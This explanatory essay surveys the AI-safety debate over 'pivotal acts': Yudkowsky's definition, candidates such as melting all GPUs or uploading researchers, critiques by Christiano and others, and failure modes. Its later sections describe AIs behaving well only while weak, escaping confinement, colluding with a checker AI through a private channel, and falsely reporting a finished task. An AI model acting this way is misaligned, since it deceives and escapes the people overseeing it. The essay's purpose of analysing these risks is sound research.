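# Pivotal acts: using AI to prevent an AI catastrophe, and what happens if the attempt fails

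## What is a pivotal act?

A pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's chance of surviving the arrival of powerful artificial intelligence (AI), typically by preventing others from building an AI that would destroy humanity. In most versions of the idea, whoever first develops a very capable AI uses it to carry out the act. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Most people who discuss the idea think that AI could cause human extinction. Some of them see a pivotal act as the most likely way for humanity to survive, while others think that planning one is dangerous.

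Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when it is powerful and unsupervised. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, though the term has no precise threshold. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* relies on a narrower standard, "STEM-level AGI", which covers human-level reasoning about the hard sciences. A reader asked whether "human-level" there means an average person or somebody at the 99.999th percentile. The STEM-level standard is probably the relevant one for pivotal acts, because most proposals have an AI do difficult science or engineering.

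The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future to the need to end this period. Working out what such a future should look like would take a long stretch of safety, which MIRI called the stable period, because people make irreversible decisions badly under severe time pressure. The acute risk period therefore has to end first, and ending it takes some new technology. MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology soon enough was to have an AGI carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. It wanted the AGI to have only the capabilities those tasks required, since every extra capability would make alignment harder. In this scheme, a pivotal act is the step in which somebody uses the technology to end the acute risk period.

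### The definition, and why Yudkowsky guarded it

The standard definition is in *Pivotal act*, an entry that Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 for the online encyclopedia Arbital and that is now on the discussion forum LessWrong. The entry now defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". A cure for cancer would be wonderful but wouldn't qualify, because it would leave open whether humanity survives AI, and if humanity doesn't survive, the cure makes no difference in the long run.

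Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that he expected people to stretch it and asked them not to. He gives the example of a funder who fears extinction and starts offering grants for "AI safety". A researcher would rather write a paper that is sure to get finished, such as one on unemployed truck drivers or legal liability when a factory machine crushes a worker. So the researcher argues that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each link may well hold, but trucking is only one of very many influences on world growth, and by a standard that loose almost any project would count as relevant to human survival. The money would then go to work that universities were going to do anyway. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody would need to police the term if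 people could put solid numbers on how much each project helps, but he didn't expect them to manage it.

"Pivotal" originally described any event that settled the long-run future or drastically changed the odds, including an AI wiping out humanity. This caused confusion because destroying the world is presumably much easier than saving it, so the answer to "what is the easiest pivotal event?" depended heavily on whether destruction counted. In November 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, rewrote the entry to match how people were already using the term. "Pivotal act" now refers only to good events. Bad ones are called "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant events" covers both.

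With this change, an act is pivotal only if it turns out well, so people can attempt a pivotal act but can't be certain beforehand that they will perform one. An attempt fails if it does not end the acute risk period, or if it ends that period by causing a catastrophe.

### Aces, uploads and theorem provers

Yudkowsky used a deck of cards to explain how pivotal events differ from merely useful ones. He was responding to the argument that companies will build voice assistants and leave general AI alone because voice assistants are what consumers want. He replied that a voice assistant does not stop somebody else from building general AI later. In his analogy, the aces are superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than people. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace appears or some other card stops the game.

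If a shuffled deck holds R red aces and B black ones, the first ace to turn up is red with probability R/(R + B), however many ordinary cards the deck contains. Most cards don't matter because adding or removing ordinary ones changes how long the game lasts but not the chance of a good ending. With one red ace and nine black ones, that chance is 10%. A card that changed the aces to nine red and one black would raise it to 90%, and that card is pivotal even though the game isn't over. A joker that permanently prevented any ace from appearing would be astronomically significant, but not necessarily good.

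The word "pivotal" marks moves that change everybody's best strategy. In Yudkowsky's analogy, a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". The word doesn't measure value, since raising the chance that eight billion people survive by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. The analogy leaves open where the line falls between 51% and 90%.

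The card analogy also treats time as irrelevant, which is only partly true of the real situation. Dealing the cards 1% more slowly would change little, but a delay of decades might matter if people used the time to change the colour of the aces. A long delay can therefore be pivotal if it comes with a workable plan for using the time.

Yudkowsky's main worked example concerns that kind of time. In it, developers have an AI that can design and build molecular machinery, and they have barred it from modelling human minds in much detail. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, fast and with as little error as possible. The AI finds a way to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. One day outside would give each researcher about 27 years of working time,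 and one year outside would give the group 500,000 researcher-years.

The fifty uploads would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail. Yudkowsky counted the upload as pivotal because they would no longer be racing everybody else at equal speed and would have practically unlimited time to check their work. The AI's contribution would also be essential, since there would be no uploads without it, whereas the trucking paper would be only one input among many.

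The contrasting case is an AI that only proves theorems. Yudkowsky took it from a dialogue in which two characters, Alice and Bob, repeatedly find and block ways for an untrustworthy AI to escape its confinement. They end with a machine that can only search for proofs of theorems chosen in advance, in the standard axiom system for mathematics. A separate program checks each proof and then discards it, so the people outside learn only that the theorem has a proof. Such a machine may well be safe, but nobody can see how to rescue humanity by learning that certain theorems are provable. Arguing that it would help alignment research by advancing mathematics repeats the trucking argument. Yudkowsky wrote that if somebody thought of a spectacularly clever use for the machine, MIRI would treat it as a high research priority.

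His other non-examples include proving the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem in mathematics), making a billion dollars on the stock market, and developing an expensive treatment that raises IQ by about five points but works poorly on very clever people. The filter also applies to disasters. If self-driving cars all malfunctioned at once and ran over many pedestrians, this would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would carry on.

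### Candidate acts

Proposed pivotal acts fall into a few families. The bluntest is to disable other developers' hardware. Training an advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, so a developer who could disable everyone else's would have no rivals for a while. It is unclear how long this would last, because people can rebuild chip factories. A single strike would only delay rivals, so a lasting halt would require the ability to keep intervening.

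Emulating human brains is meant to make one group of researchers so fast that their rivals' progress stops mattering, without interfering with the rivals themselves. Arbital lists a related possibility, raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive today.

An AI might also solve alignment itself and give its makers a reliable method for building safe systems. This seems like the most direct route and is the least forceful, but the acute risk period would continue if a developer ignored the method or applied it badly. The method would have to be cheap and convincing enough for every developer to adopt, or the AI's makers would have to follow it with something that stops the holdouts.

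Another candidate is enforcing a worldwide ban, with AI providing the means to detect and stop prohibited projects. Yudkowsky placed this near the boundary of what counts as a pivotal act. His list of potential pivotal acts includes preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage. But he lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies only as a borderline case.

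LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, an index of posts on the subject, runs from a November 2021 dialogue between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo to an August 2025 post offering an improved version of the idea. It also includes a 2022 post on getting pivotal acts from mathematical AIs and a 2024 question about whether bacteria that decompose metal might be a weak pivotal act, meaning one that needs only an AI too weak to be dangerous.

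The example most people remember is Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train most large AI models. In the fullest version, an AGI builds self-replicating microscopic machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU on Earth. Yudkowsky said repeatedly that he did not advocate this. He offered it as a rough measure, and a slight overestimate, of the power a pivotal act would take. He pointed out that it had to be an overestimate, because if nothing easier would work, burning the GPUs would be the right answer and he could hardly reject it. He also thought it was a poor choice technically, because machines that had to find chips all over a complicated world would be needlessly difficult to align.

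Yudkowsky's reason for using a GPU shutdown as a stand-in was political. Every pivotal act he knew of, including the one he favoured, was outside the range of what people will discuss respectably, so he preferred not to name his choice. This makes his position hard to assess, because readers can't compare the undisclosed act with the stand-in. He also used the stand-in to test proposals for making AI safe, by asking whether they could align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. He found that many either couldn't produce a system that powerful or couldn't keep it safe.

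### Broad and narrow uses, and who would act

The vivid GPU example has probably helped narrow the term. In much of the debate, "pivotal act" now means only forcibly stopping all rival AI projects. The researcher Andrew Critch criticised the idea in this sense when he proposed pivotal processes, in which many institutions reach the same result through many actions.

An act can fit either the broad or the narrow meaning without fitting the other. Uploading fifty researchers is pivotal under Yudkowsky's definition even if no rival project shuts down. Shutting down every rival might not be pivotal under that definition if the people who did it then made a fatal mistake. Specialists confuse the two meanings too. In 2024 ThomasCederborg published a LessWrong post arguing that a "Pivotal Act AI" might not buy much time. A reader objected that an act which doesn't buy ample time is not pivotal by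 definition. Another reader pointed to the upload example, where success is not guaranteed either. ThomasCederborg eventually changed the title to name the act he meant, and it now begins "Shutting down all competing AI projects".

Neither meaning specifies who acts. A pivotal act could be carried out by a company, a government, or a group of governments under a treaty. People often picture a lone company acting secretly and without permission, and several of the strongest objections apply specifically to that case. MIRI expected that AGI might come from "anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large-scale multinational collaboration". It cared more about whether the project had qualities such as tight security, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good and a large enough lead to spend time on safety. In 2017 it believed that no existing project had all of them. Who acts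 makes little difference to the technical danger of using a poorly aligned AI, but it strongly affects the act's legitimacy and how rivals would react.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something close to a pivotal act four years before Yudkowsky's entry. He wanted humanity to consider building an AI moderately smarter than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a large force of robots. It would keep dangerous technology in check while people worked out what to do next. It would resist changes to its own goals and refrain from actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel admitted that the 200-year limit was arbitrary and that he disliked the plan because he hates bosses.

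He built the case on five premises. Halting technological progress is not practical. As technology advances, ever smaller groups can do ever greater damage, and people become less able to monitor the danger. A nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a wonderful future. And a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. A year later he developed the proposal in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), which also allowed for a nanny that held back dramatically superhuman AI forever.

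LessWrong's *Nanny AI* records Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making any powerful AI friendly. If they are right, a nanny would not be much easier to build. Goertzel granted that the nanny might misread its goals, and even the instruction to stay open to correction. He thought the project should be judged against the alternatives, and people still argue about pivotal acts in those terms.

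The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an earlier, more abstract version of the idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in AI might use that lead to stop others from catching up, which is a pivotal act in the narrow sense, though he didn't use the term. He thought a singleton could prevent arms races that a collection of independent states could not. He also warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad, because no neighbour remains to overtake it, take in its refugees or set it a better example.

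In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the name "decisive strategic advantage" to a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. KatjaGrace (2014) opened an online reading group's discussion of the idea in *Superintelligence 7*, where participants considered whether the atomic bomb had given the United States such an advantage. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 had it been ruthless enough. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a great deal of territory and industry. Grace found the first view plausible, but noted that the United States was already a large part of the world and that a small group inside it would have struggled to do the same. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction.

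A pivotal act can fall short of domination. It has to block one kind of technology, or change the conditions under which people develop it, and in principle the AI could do a single task and stop. Yudkowsky thought the central question about deliberately limited AI was which act is big enough to matter, yet narrow enough that an AI built to do only that would be far safer to build. At one extreme, a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe but can't save anyone. At the other, a machine able to run the planet for two centuries could certainly stop its rivals, if somebody knew how to align it.

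## Why do some people think a pivotal act is necessary?

People who think a pivotal act is necessary start from the claim that powerful AI won't stay in a few hands. Yudkowsky set out the argument in June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Four consecutive items on that list amount to this:

1. Once one developer can build an AI that could destroy the world, others will be able to do the same within a few years.
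2. If the leading developers all hold back, they only delay this, unless progress in computer hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth.
3. Sooner or later, somebody who can build such an AI will build it without aligning it, and it will kill everybody.
4. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop the other developers.
5. So if humanity is to survive, somebody has to use a dangerous AI for one very large task that stops the rest, while only a few developers have AGI.

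Yudkowsky guessed that five other actors would catch up with the leader within two years. GPUs are already widespread and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so building an AGI takes a shrinking share of the world's computing power. In an online debate with Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky said the leaders would be ahead by three months to two years at best.

The premise that some developer will eventually build an unaligned AGI gets stronger as the number of developers grows. If six developers each had a 90% chance of never building one, and their choices were independent, the chance that all six would avoid it would be about 53%. With twenty developers, it would be about 12%. But real developers don't choose independently. A treaty, a bad scare or a cheap safety method would influence all of them at once, and critics of the argument put much of their hope in something like this.

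Yudkowsky's claim about restraint had one exception, a complete worldwide halt. In 2022 he saw no prospect of one, partly because the heads of some large laboratories openly disdained talk of AGI safety. MIRI has since turned to pursuing a halt, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from its Technical Governance Team propose an international agreement to stop dangerous AI development.

Yudkowsky didn't welcome the conclusion that a pivotal act is necessary. Whoever acted would have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first use of an AI so powerful that nobody could correct a failure afterwards, and he didn't think anyone was on course to do that. But he argued that using AI for a smaller, safer task wouldn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

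### Is there a weak pivotal act?

The easiest way out of the argument would be a weak pivotal act, one that stops every other developer but needs only a modest AI. Yudkowsky holds that nobody has found one because none exists. If the act took so little power, he argues, people could do it now without the AI. They can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. An AI that could overcome those opponents would have to do something its makers couldn't work out for themselves, and he thinks weakness alone can't make such an AI safe. He compared it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its safety features keep working.

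His example of a harmless task was setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything, which he thought would be "cool" but wouldn't stop anyone.

He also argued from how developers train AIs. They can make an AI very good at a task by letting it fail millions of times, safely and at little expense. They can't let it fail a million times at building nanotechnology, and people would notice before it had failed a thousand times at burning all the GPUs. To do either, an AI would have to extend its abilities far beyond anything it had practised, and its alignment would have to carry over as well.

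The dilemma is a good test for proposals but not a proof, because it assumes that an AI can only help by being cleverer than people. AI could help in at least two other ways, one of which is by adding more workers. A hundred thousand competent AI workers who never sleep could finish projects that nobody can staff today, even if none of them did anything superhuman. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects something like this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky's list. He thinks early AIs will carry out impressive projects by learning many smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining them in large collaborations, at first with many human colleagues. Yudkowsky could answer that a workforce of that size would itself be dangerous, whatever its members are like individually.

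Another possible pivotal act is to demonstrate that an AI has tried to deceive its developers. This doesn't take great power, but people can't do it until an AI tries to deceive them. The demonstration would be pivotal only if the people who saw it then stopped every dangerous project, which depends on politics.

A theorem-proving AI could perform a weak pivotal act if a proof would save the world. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which aliens have promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. People could then try to build a shallow AI that found the proof by memorising an enormous number of patterns and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out.

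Ngo's candidate was alignment research. He suggested that people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but tend far less to pursue goals in it, and then ask them for help. Yudkowsky replied that solving alignment is more dangerous than designing tiny machines, because the AI has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He also doubted that anyone could separate the useful abilities from the harmful ones. An AI that is very good at driving red cars can also drive blue cars, and he thought that science and taking over the world have more in common than they appear to. He granted that a mathematics AI at the general level of a "village idiot" would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

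### What could a machine that only predicts do?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines an AI much like the one Ngo described, a language model that only predicts what someone would observe, given some other observation. Its users might show it a researcher starting a project and ask for the paper that appears a year later. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists several ways to use such a model for a pivotal act. Because the model has no aims of its own, these are some of the most serious candidates for a weak pivotal act.

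Of the possible uses, they spent the most time on having the model produce AI safety research. They believe they can keep such a model aligned only if its abilities stay within what some person or group could ever achieve without AI. That limit still allows a great deal if the model can quickly predict years of work.

Developers could also use the model as an alarm by having it predict, before they release a new AGI, what the world will look like afterwards. They could probably trust a prediction of ruin, and it might persuade them to stop. But they couldn't trust a prediction that all will be well, because an AGI that had seized control might make every camera show a happy world. The alarm would therefore only catch AGIs too weak to fake the footage.

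The model could also test many arguments and actions to find which would best persuade other developers to slow down or join forces. The authors thought its predictions might be safe to use for this over a few days or a week, though still quite risky, and they worried that it would produce convincing arguments for false claims. They also considered asking it for whole brain emulation or nanoscale manufacturing, but weren't sure how a developer would use either. A developer could also get rich by selling predictions about unrelated technologies, and pay capabilities researchers to work on something else.

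None of these clearly avoids Yudkowsky's dilemma. The alarm and the money look relatively safe, but neither stops a determined rival, and Yudkowsky gives making a billion dollars as an example of an act that isn't pivotal. Brain emulation might be enough, judging by his story of fifty uploaded researchers, but it is the sort of engineering he considers dangerous. The predictor could be dangerous even though it only predicts. If it assigns a high probability to a malign superintelligence having written the text it has to continue, it will continue the text as that superintelligence would.

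Hubinger and colleagues also independently supported the premise about proliferation. They argued that once one team has a powerful predictor, others will soon have equally good ones, and that asking a reckless question takes far fewer resources than training a model. Even if only one predictor existed, someone on the team might ask it about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire, and read a manipulative answer. They concluded that those in the lead would have to do something transformative quickly.

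However, they expected developers to use steadily better predictors for all these purposes at once, not to perform a single act. This would start well before any model was strong enough to change the world alone. An early predictor might imitate one researcher who had slept well and was in a good mood, and many such days of work in a row would already be very useful.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano develops this alternative into a general objection to pivotal acts. He accepts much of Yudkowsky's case, including that dangerous AI could arrive soon and without a clear warning, that a takeover might look like a sudden coup, and that agreeing not to build powerful AI is a difficult policy problem of a kind governments have often failed to solve. He also agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating this with the separate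 claim that people can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures beforehand.

Christiano thinks aligned AIs can make the world safer in many ways, none of which has to be pivotal. They can advance alignment research, show convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up what he calls "free energy", the openings that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For instance, if aligned AIs are already doing the profitable work and have fixed the insecure computers, a new unaligned AI has less to seize. He expects AIs to speed up alignment research substantially by the time they can double the pace of AI research as a whole. He also rejects Yudkowsky's view that people couldn't check the important work an AI gave them, arguing that in almost every field checking a result is much easier than producing it.

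Small contributions could add up to safety if they provide extra time as well as progress. One participant in these debates compared this to life extension, where a person could live indefinitely if medicine added more than a year of life expectancy every year. Suppose developers have two years before AI becomes lethal. If each year of work delays that deadline by six months, they get four years in total. If each year of work delays it by nine tenths of a year, they get twenty, and if the delay is a full year, the deadline never arrives. No single contribution is decisive in any of these cases. But the outcome depends on how much delay each year of work produces, and that could be very little if AI improves suddenly.

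Defenders of pivotal acts reply that the acute risk period has to end at some point, and that many helpful projects together may never end it. One person sympathetic to the broader objection agreed that many vague plans sound useful but wouldn't get humanity out of danger even if they were all combined. This reply also applies in part to Christiano's view. As one reader of his work noted, help from early AIs could postpone the point at which alignment failures become fatal, but not forever, so people would still need a complete solution eventually. Christiano claims they could reach one without any one developer having to stop all the others.

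Christiano also objects to Yudkowsky's account of how one laboratory would stop the others. Many of Yudkowsky's examples have a laboratory gain overwhelming power and use it for something modest, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky badly underestimates how strongly they would respond, and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret. If he is right, even someone with a well-aligned AI may be unable to carry out the proposed act.

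### Is one decisive act the right way to think about it?

Other critics object to the concept itself. In a 2022 exchange, one of them argued that "pivotal act" draws an artificial line through the range of things people can do. The definition excludes a programme with an 80% chance of getting another 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously, although a few such programmes might matter enormously. The critic compared AI safety to nuclear power. A squad of soldiers could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by bursting into the control room and shutting the reactor down properly, but engineers make reactors safe by adding protection at many points, so that one failure doesn't lead to another.

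The critic added that one sharp division tends to produce others. Someone who divides actions into pivotal and useless will also divide AIs into strong ones, which can perform pivotal acts, and weak ones, which can't. A tool for understanding weak AIs then looks worthless because it won't work on strong ones. This is a fair criticism of the claim that no weak pivotal act exists. If danger and usefulness both increase by degrees, the important question is how much useful work people can get from AIs at each level of danger, and a yes-or-no answer about weak AIs doesn't settle it.

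The defender in that exchange thought the objection was too general. Gradual improvement may well solve most complicated problems, the defender argued, but someone who relied on that rule would get no warning when they met an exception, and with AGI the exception would kill everyone. When the critic asked for examples of pivotal acts from the last three billion years, the defender answered that AGI is new and that we can learn little about it from the history of other things.

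The critic also suggested that people who expect doom will favour wild gambles because they have little to lose. The defender disagreed, comparing a pivotal act to a very specific key for a very specific lock, chosen because it fits, not to randomise the outcome. The comparison clears up a misunderstanding, since an act that merely makes the future less predictable would not count as pivotal. It doesn't show that only one kind of act would work, or that anyone can carry it out. The critic put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2 to 5%. The defender gave the same range for the chance that, if the future is saved, a gradual, many-sided process will be what saves it.

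### What DeepMind's researchers thought in 2022

Specialists outside MIRI were also divided. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects posts by the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, including an August 2022 survey of eight members' opinions on Yudkowsky's list. In their joint summary, the eight listed the necessity of a pivotal act among the claims they disagreed with most. They agreed that the acute risk period has to end, but did not accept that a few actors would end it with one discrete, unilateral action.

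The survey also includes anonymous comments on each claim, each with the commenter's rating. These counts cover only the comments, so they don't add up to eight.

| Yudkowsky's claim | Agree or mostly agree | Unclear | Disagree or mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Building only a very weak AI isn't enough | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A pivotal act is necessary | 1 | 2 | 2 |
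| There are no weak pivotal acts | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The act needs an AI that could kill everybody | 2 | 0 | 2 |

More commenters agreed that there are no weak pivotal acts than agreed that a pivotal act is necessary. All three who agreed about weak acts attached a condition, such as requiring the act to be discrete and powerful, or to prevent any other AGI from ever existing. The two answers are compatible, because if a pivotal act must meet conditions like these, a modest AI can't perform one, but people may not need one. One commenter thought humans could end the acute risk period themselves, and another thought narrow AI could help them cooperate.

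The survey is weak evidence about who is right. It covered only eight people on one team, and they often accepted a claim as worded while doubting that it mattered much for the overall risk. A single rating couldn't capture both judgments, and the organiser later regretted not asking for two. About a year later, the organiser hadn't repeated the survey but was somewhat more hopeful about international cooperation. The organiser also thought that AI's usefulness for alignment research was so far slightly ahead of its ability to deceive, but warned that its ability to deceive could overtake its usefulness.

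### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute is about how quickly AI goes from useful to lethal. The defender of the lock-and-key view reasoned that AGI is an invention, and that inventions go from not working to working all at once. General ability also spreads easily across subjects. Humans learned physics and chemistry with minds that evolved for other things, so an AI that became excellent at one science would probably be at least decent at the rest. A developer might then have a dangerous AI before anybody had time for years of small contributions. Christiano expects AIs to improve gradually, including at improving themselves, so that aligned ones do a great deal of research before any AI can overpower humanity. He still thinks AI could go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable within years, and possibly within months.

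The sides also disagree about whether defence can keep up with attack. One defender asked critics what would prevent disaster if anybody could train a world-destroying AI on a home computer. A critic answered that governments and companies would have much stronger AIs, which could expose the home-made AI's plans and deny it resources. That defence would work if taking over the world requires money, computers and human help, because the stronger side then has a chance to notice the attempt. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI secretly makes microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone within the same second. A stronger AI would be little use after such an attack, so somebody would have to stop every dangerous AI project in advance.

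The remaining disagreement is about institutions. The same critic pointed out that only a handful of countries have nuclear weapons and that the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but admitted that governments have done poorly at controlling research that makes viruses more dangerous. In 2019, Christiano gave even odds that humanity would rise to a challenge of this size, and the response to COVID made him more pessimistic. He still thinks the chance that governments will restrict powerful computers through ordinary politics is much higher than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's chance of surviving at all.

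## How could an attempt fail and make things worse?

If a developer with a powerful AI decides that a pivotal act is necessary and attempts one, at least six things have to go right. The AI has to be aligned for this particular task and capable of carrying it out. The act has to reach every rival, and its effect has to last. The people behind it have to survive the political response and use their time and power well.

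As an illustration, if each condition had an 80% chance of holding and none affected the others, the chance of all six holding would be about 26% (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The table shows where the other attempts would first go wrong.

| Condition | Attempts that first fail here | Likely result | Can people undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is aligned for the task | 20% | The AI uses its new power for something else | Not if it takes control |
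| The AI is capable enough | 16% | The act stops halfway | Yes, if the makers notice before they start |
| The act reaches every rival | 13% | At least one dangerous project continues | Partly |
| The effect lasts | 10% | Rivals rebuild | Partly |
| The actors survive the response | 8% | A government takes the AI | Probably not |
| The actors use their time and power well | 7% | A few people rule permanently, or launch a flawed second AI | Probably not |
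| All six hold | 26% | The acute risk period ends | |

How much worse a failure leaves the world depends on what would have happened without the attempt. Yudkowsky expected everyone to die, so in 2022 he was willing to accept an AGI that would carry out a pivotal engineering task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who thought humanity would probably survive without a pivotal act would find that risk far too high.

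### The first critical try

Developers can't prepare an AI for a task by letting it fail when failure would be lethal. They have to train its alignment at a safe level of ability and hope that it carries over to a dangerous level on the first critical try.

Yudkowsky doubts that earlier tests will reveal every problem, because some may first appear at a dangerous level of capability. An AI with no chance of overpowering its makers gains nothing by trying. More ability or better equipment might give it a good chance, and the pivotal act could be the first time it has one. Good behaviour in every earlier test would therefore not distinguish an aligned AI from one that behaves well only while it is weak.

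In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whom to trust with money. A safe test differs from the real situation because it is safe. Lending somebody ten dollars won't tell you whether to trust them with a billion, because a thief can work out which sum is worth stealing.

He also draws on spaceflight. In 1992 NASA launched the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the relevant physics, but a test on Earth could hardly have reproduced eleven months in zero gravity. An earlier probe, Viking 1, could receive software corrections by radio after it landed. In 1982 engineers sent one to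 protect its battery, but they accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna and never regained contact. An off switch for an AI has the same weakness if the AI's failure can disable the switch.

Carrying out a pivotal act adds to the danger of having a powerful AI, because the developer has to relax the AI's confinement so it can do the job, and a mistake would matter most at that point. In many stories of AI takeover, the AI first has to escape, perhaps by reaching the internet without permission and paying somebody to mix the materials it needs. A developer who asks an AI to build microscopic machines has already given it the equipment and permission to use it.

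Yudkowsky argues that even if the operators asked to see the plan first, any plan they could fully check would be too weak to be pivotal, since the AI is useful only because it knows things they don't. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct air conditioner design and still not understand why the air comes out cold. Christiano thinks checking is much easier than inventing, but his view seems stronger for research, where people can spend months repeating an experiment, than for a single fast, worldwide operation.

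People might use a second AI to check the first one's designs. Yudkowsky thinks that two sufficiently intelligent AIs would cooperate against people, because the one designing a machine could promise the other a share of the gains for approving it. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this danger as partly avoidable, because the AIs might need a private channel to coordinate and people could deny them one. He thinks denying them one may be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but hard to maintain against AIs whose activities people can't understand.

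Carlsmith also points out that a critical try needn't be frightening. Sipping from a new bottle of water is one, because the sip would be fatal if the water were poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People have also done very hard things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. The worry about AI therefore also depends on the claim that safe experiments won't be similar enough to the real thing.

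Yudkowsky's critics disagree with him here. Christiano expects developers to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error. The researcher Sam Marks has argued that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to practise. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AIs, and some readers of *Irretrievability* concluded that the real dispute is over whether they will learn enough. One compared this to asking whether a painter will sell enough pictures to cover the rent, which can't be answered by saying that pictures bring in money. Historical comparisons can't settle how much developers will learn. Yudkowsky's examples show that careful people can fail at a first attempt, but some space probes do reach Mars, and the examples don't show how likely failure is in this case.

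If alignment fails during the act, the damage depends on how it fails. One reader thought the main issue was whether the AI would be scheming to seize power. An AI that had merely learned to cheat might disable a few chips and report that it had disabled them all, and its makers could then switch it off. If the AI took control, they could no longer do so, and the attempt would have caused the disaster they meant to prevent, perhaps years before a rival could have caused it.

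Carlsmith would rather avoid that position by keeping power spread widely enough that no single AI could take over. Using one dominant AI for a pivotal act means deliberately giving up this protection. Even if the act succeeds, someone may later build a more powerful AI, and using it would be another critical try.

### Could the result be worse than extinction?

A misaligned AI would most likely kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) considered the rarer possibility that an AI produces a future worse than everyone dying, which he called a hyperexistential risk. He thought an almost aligned AI could be closer to this outcome than one whose goals had nothing to do with people.

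Suppose developers manage to write down a function, V, that scores every possible future by how good it really is, and build an AI to maximise it. An AI that maximises −V would bring about the worst possible future, and the two designs differ by only a minus sign. In a badly designed system, a cosmic ray striking a single bit of memory might flip that sign. An AI that contains V is also a target for extortion, because V can be used to work out exactly which threat would be most effective.

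Developers could try to guard against a flipped sign by adding a decoy to the AI's goal, but Yudkowsky thought this would fail. The goal would be U = V + W, where W assigns an enormous penalty to something harmless, such as a sheet of paper with a particular code on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with that paper instead of torturing people. In his view, though, an AI with the correct sign could see that nobody would make the paper unless W singled it out. Its best way to avoid the penalty would be to leave W out of its successor, which would then have no decoy.

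He preferred to keep a full description of human values out of early AIs. A developer could instead build an AI that does one task and avoids every side effect its operators haven't approved. People training it on examples could give the same "bad" label to death and to anything worse than death, so that the AI never learned to distinguish them. Flipping the AI's goal would then still be disastrous, but it wouldn't direct the AI towards the worst outcomes.

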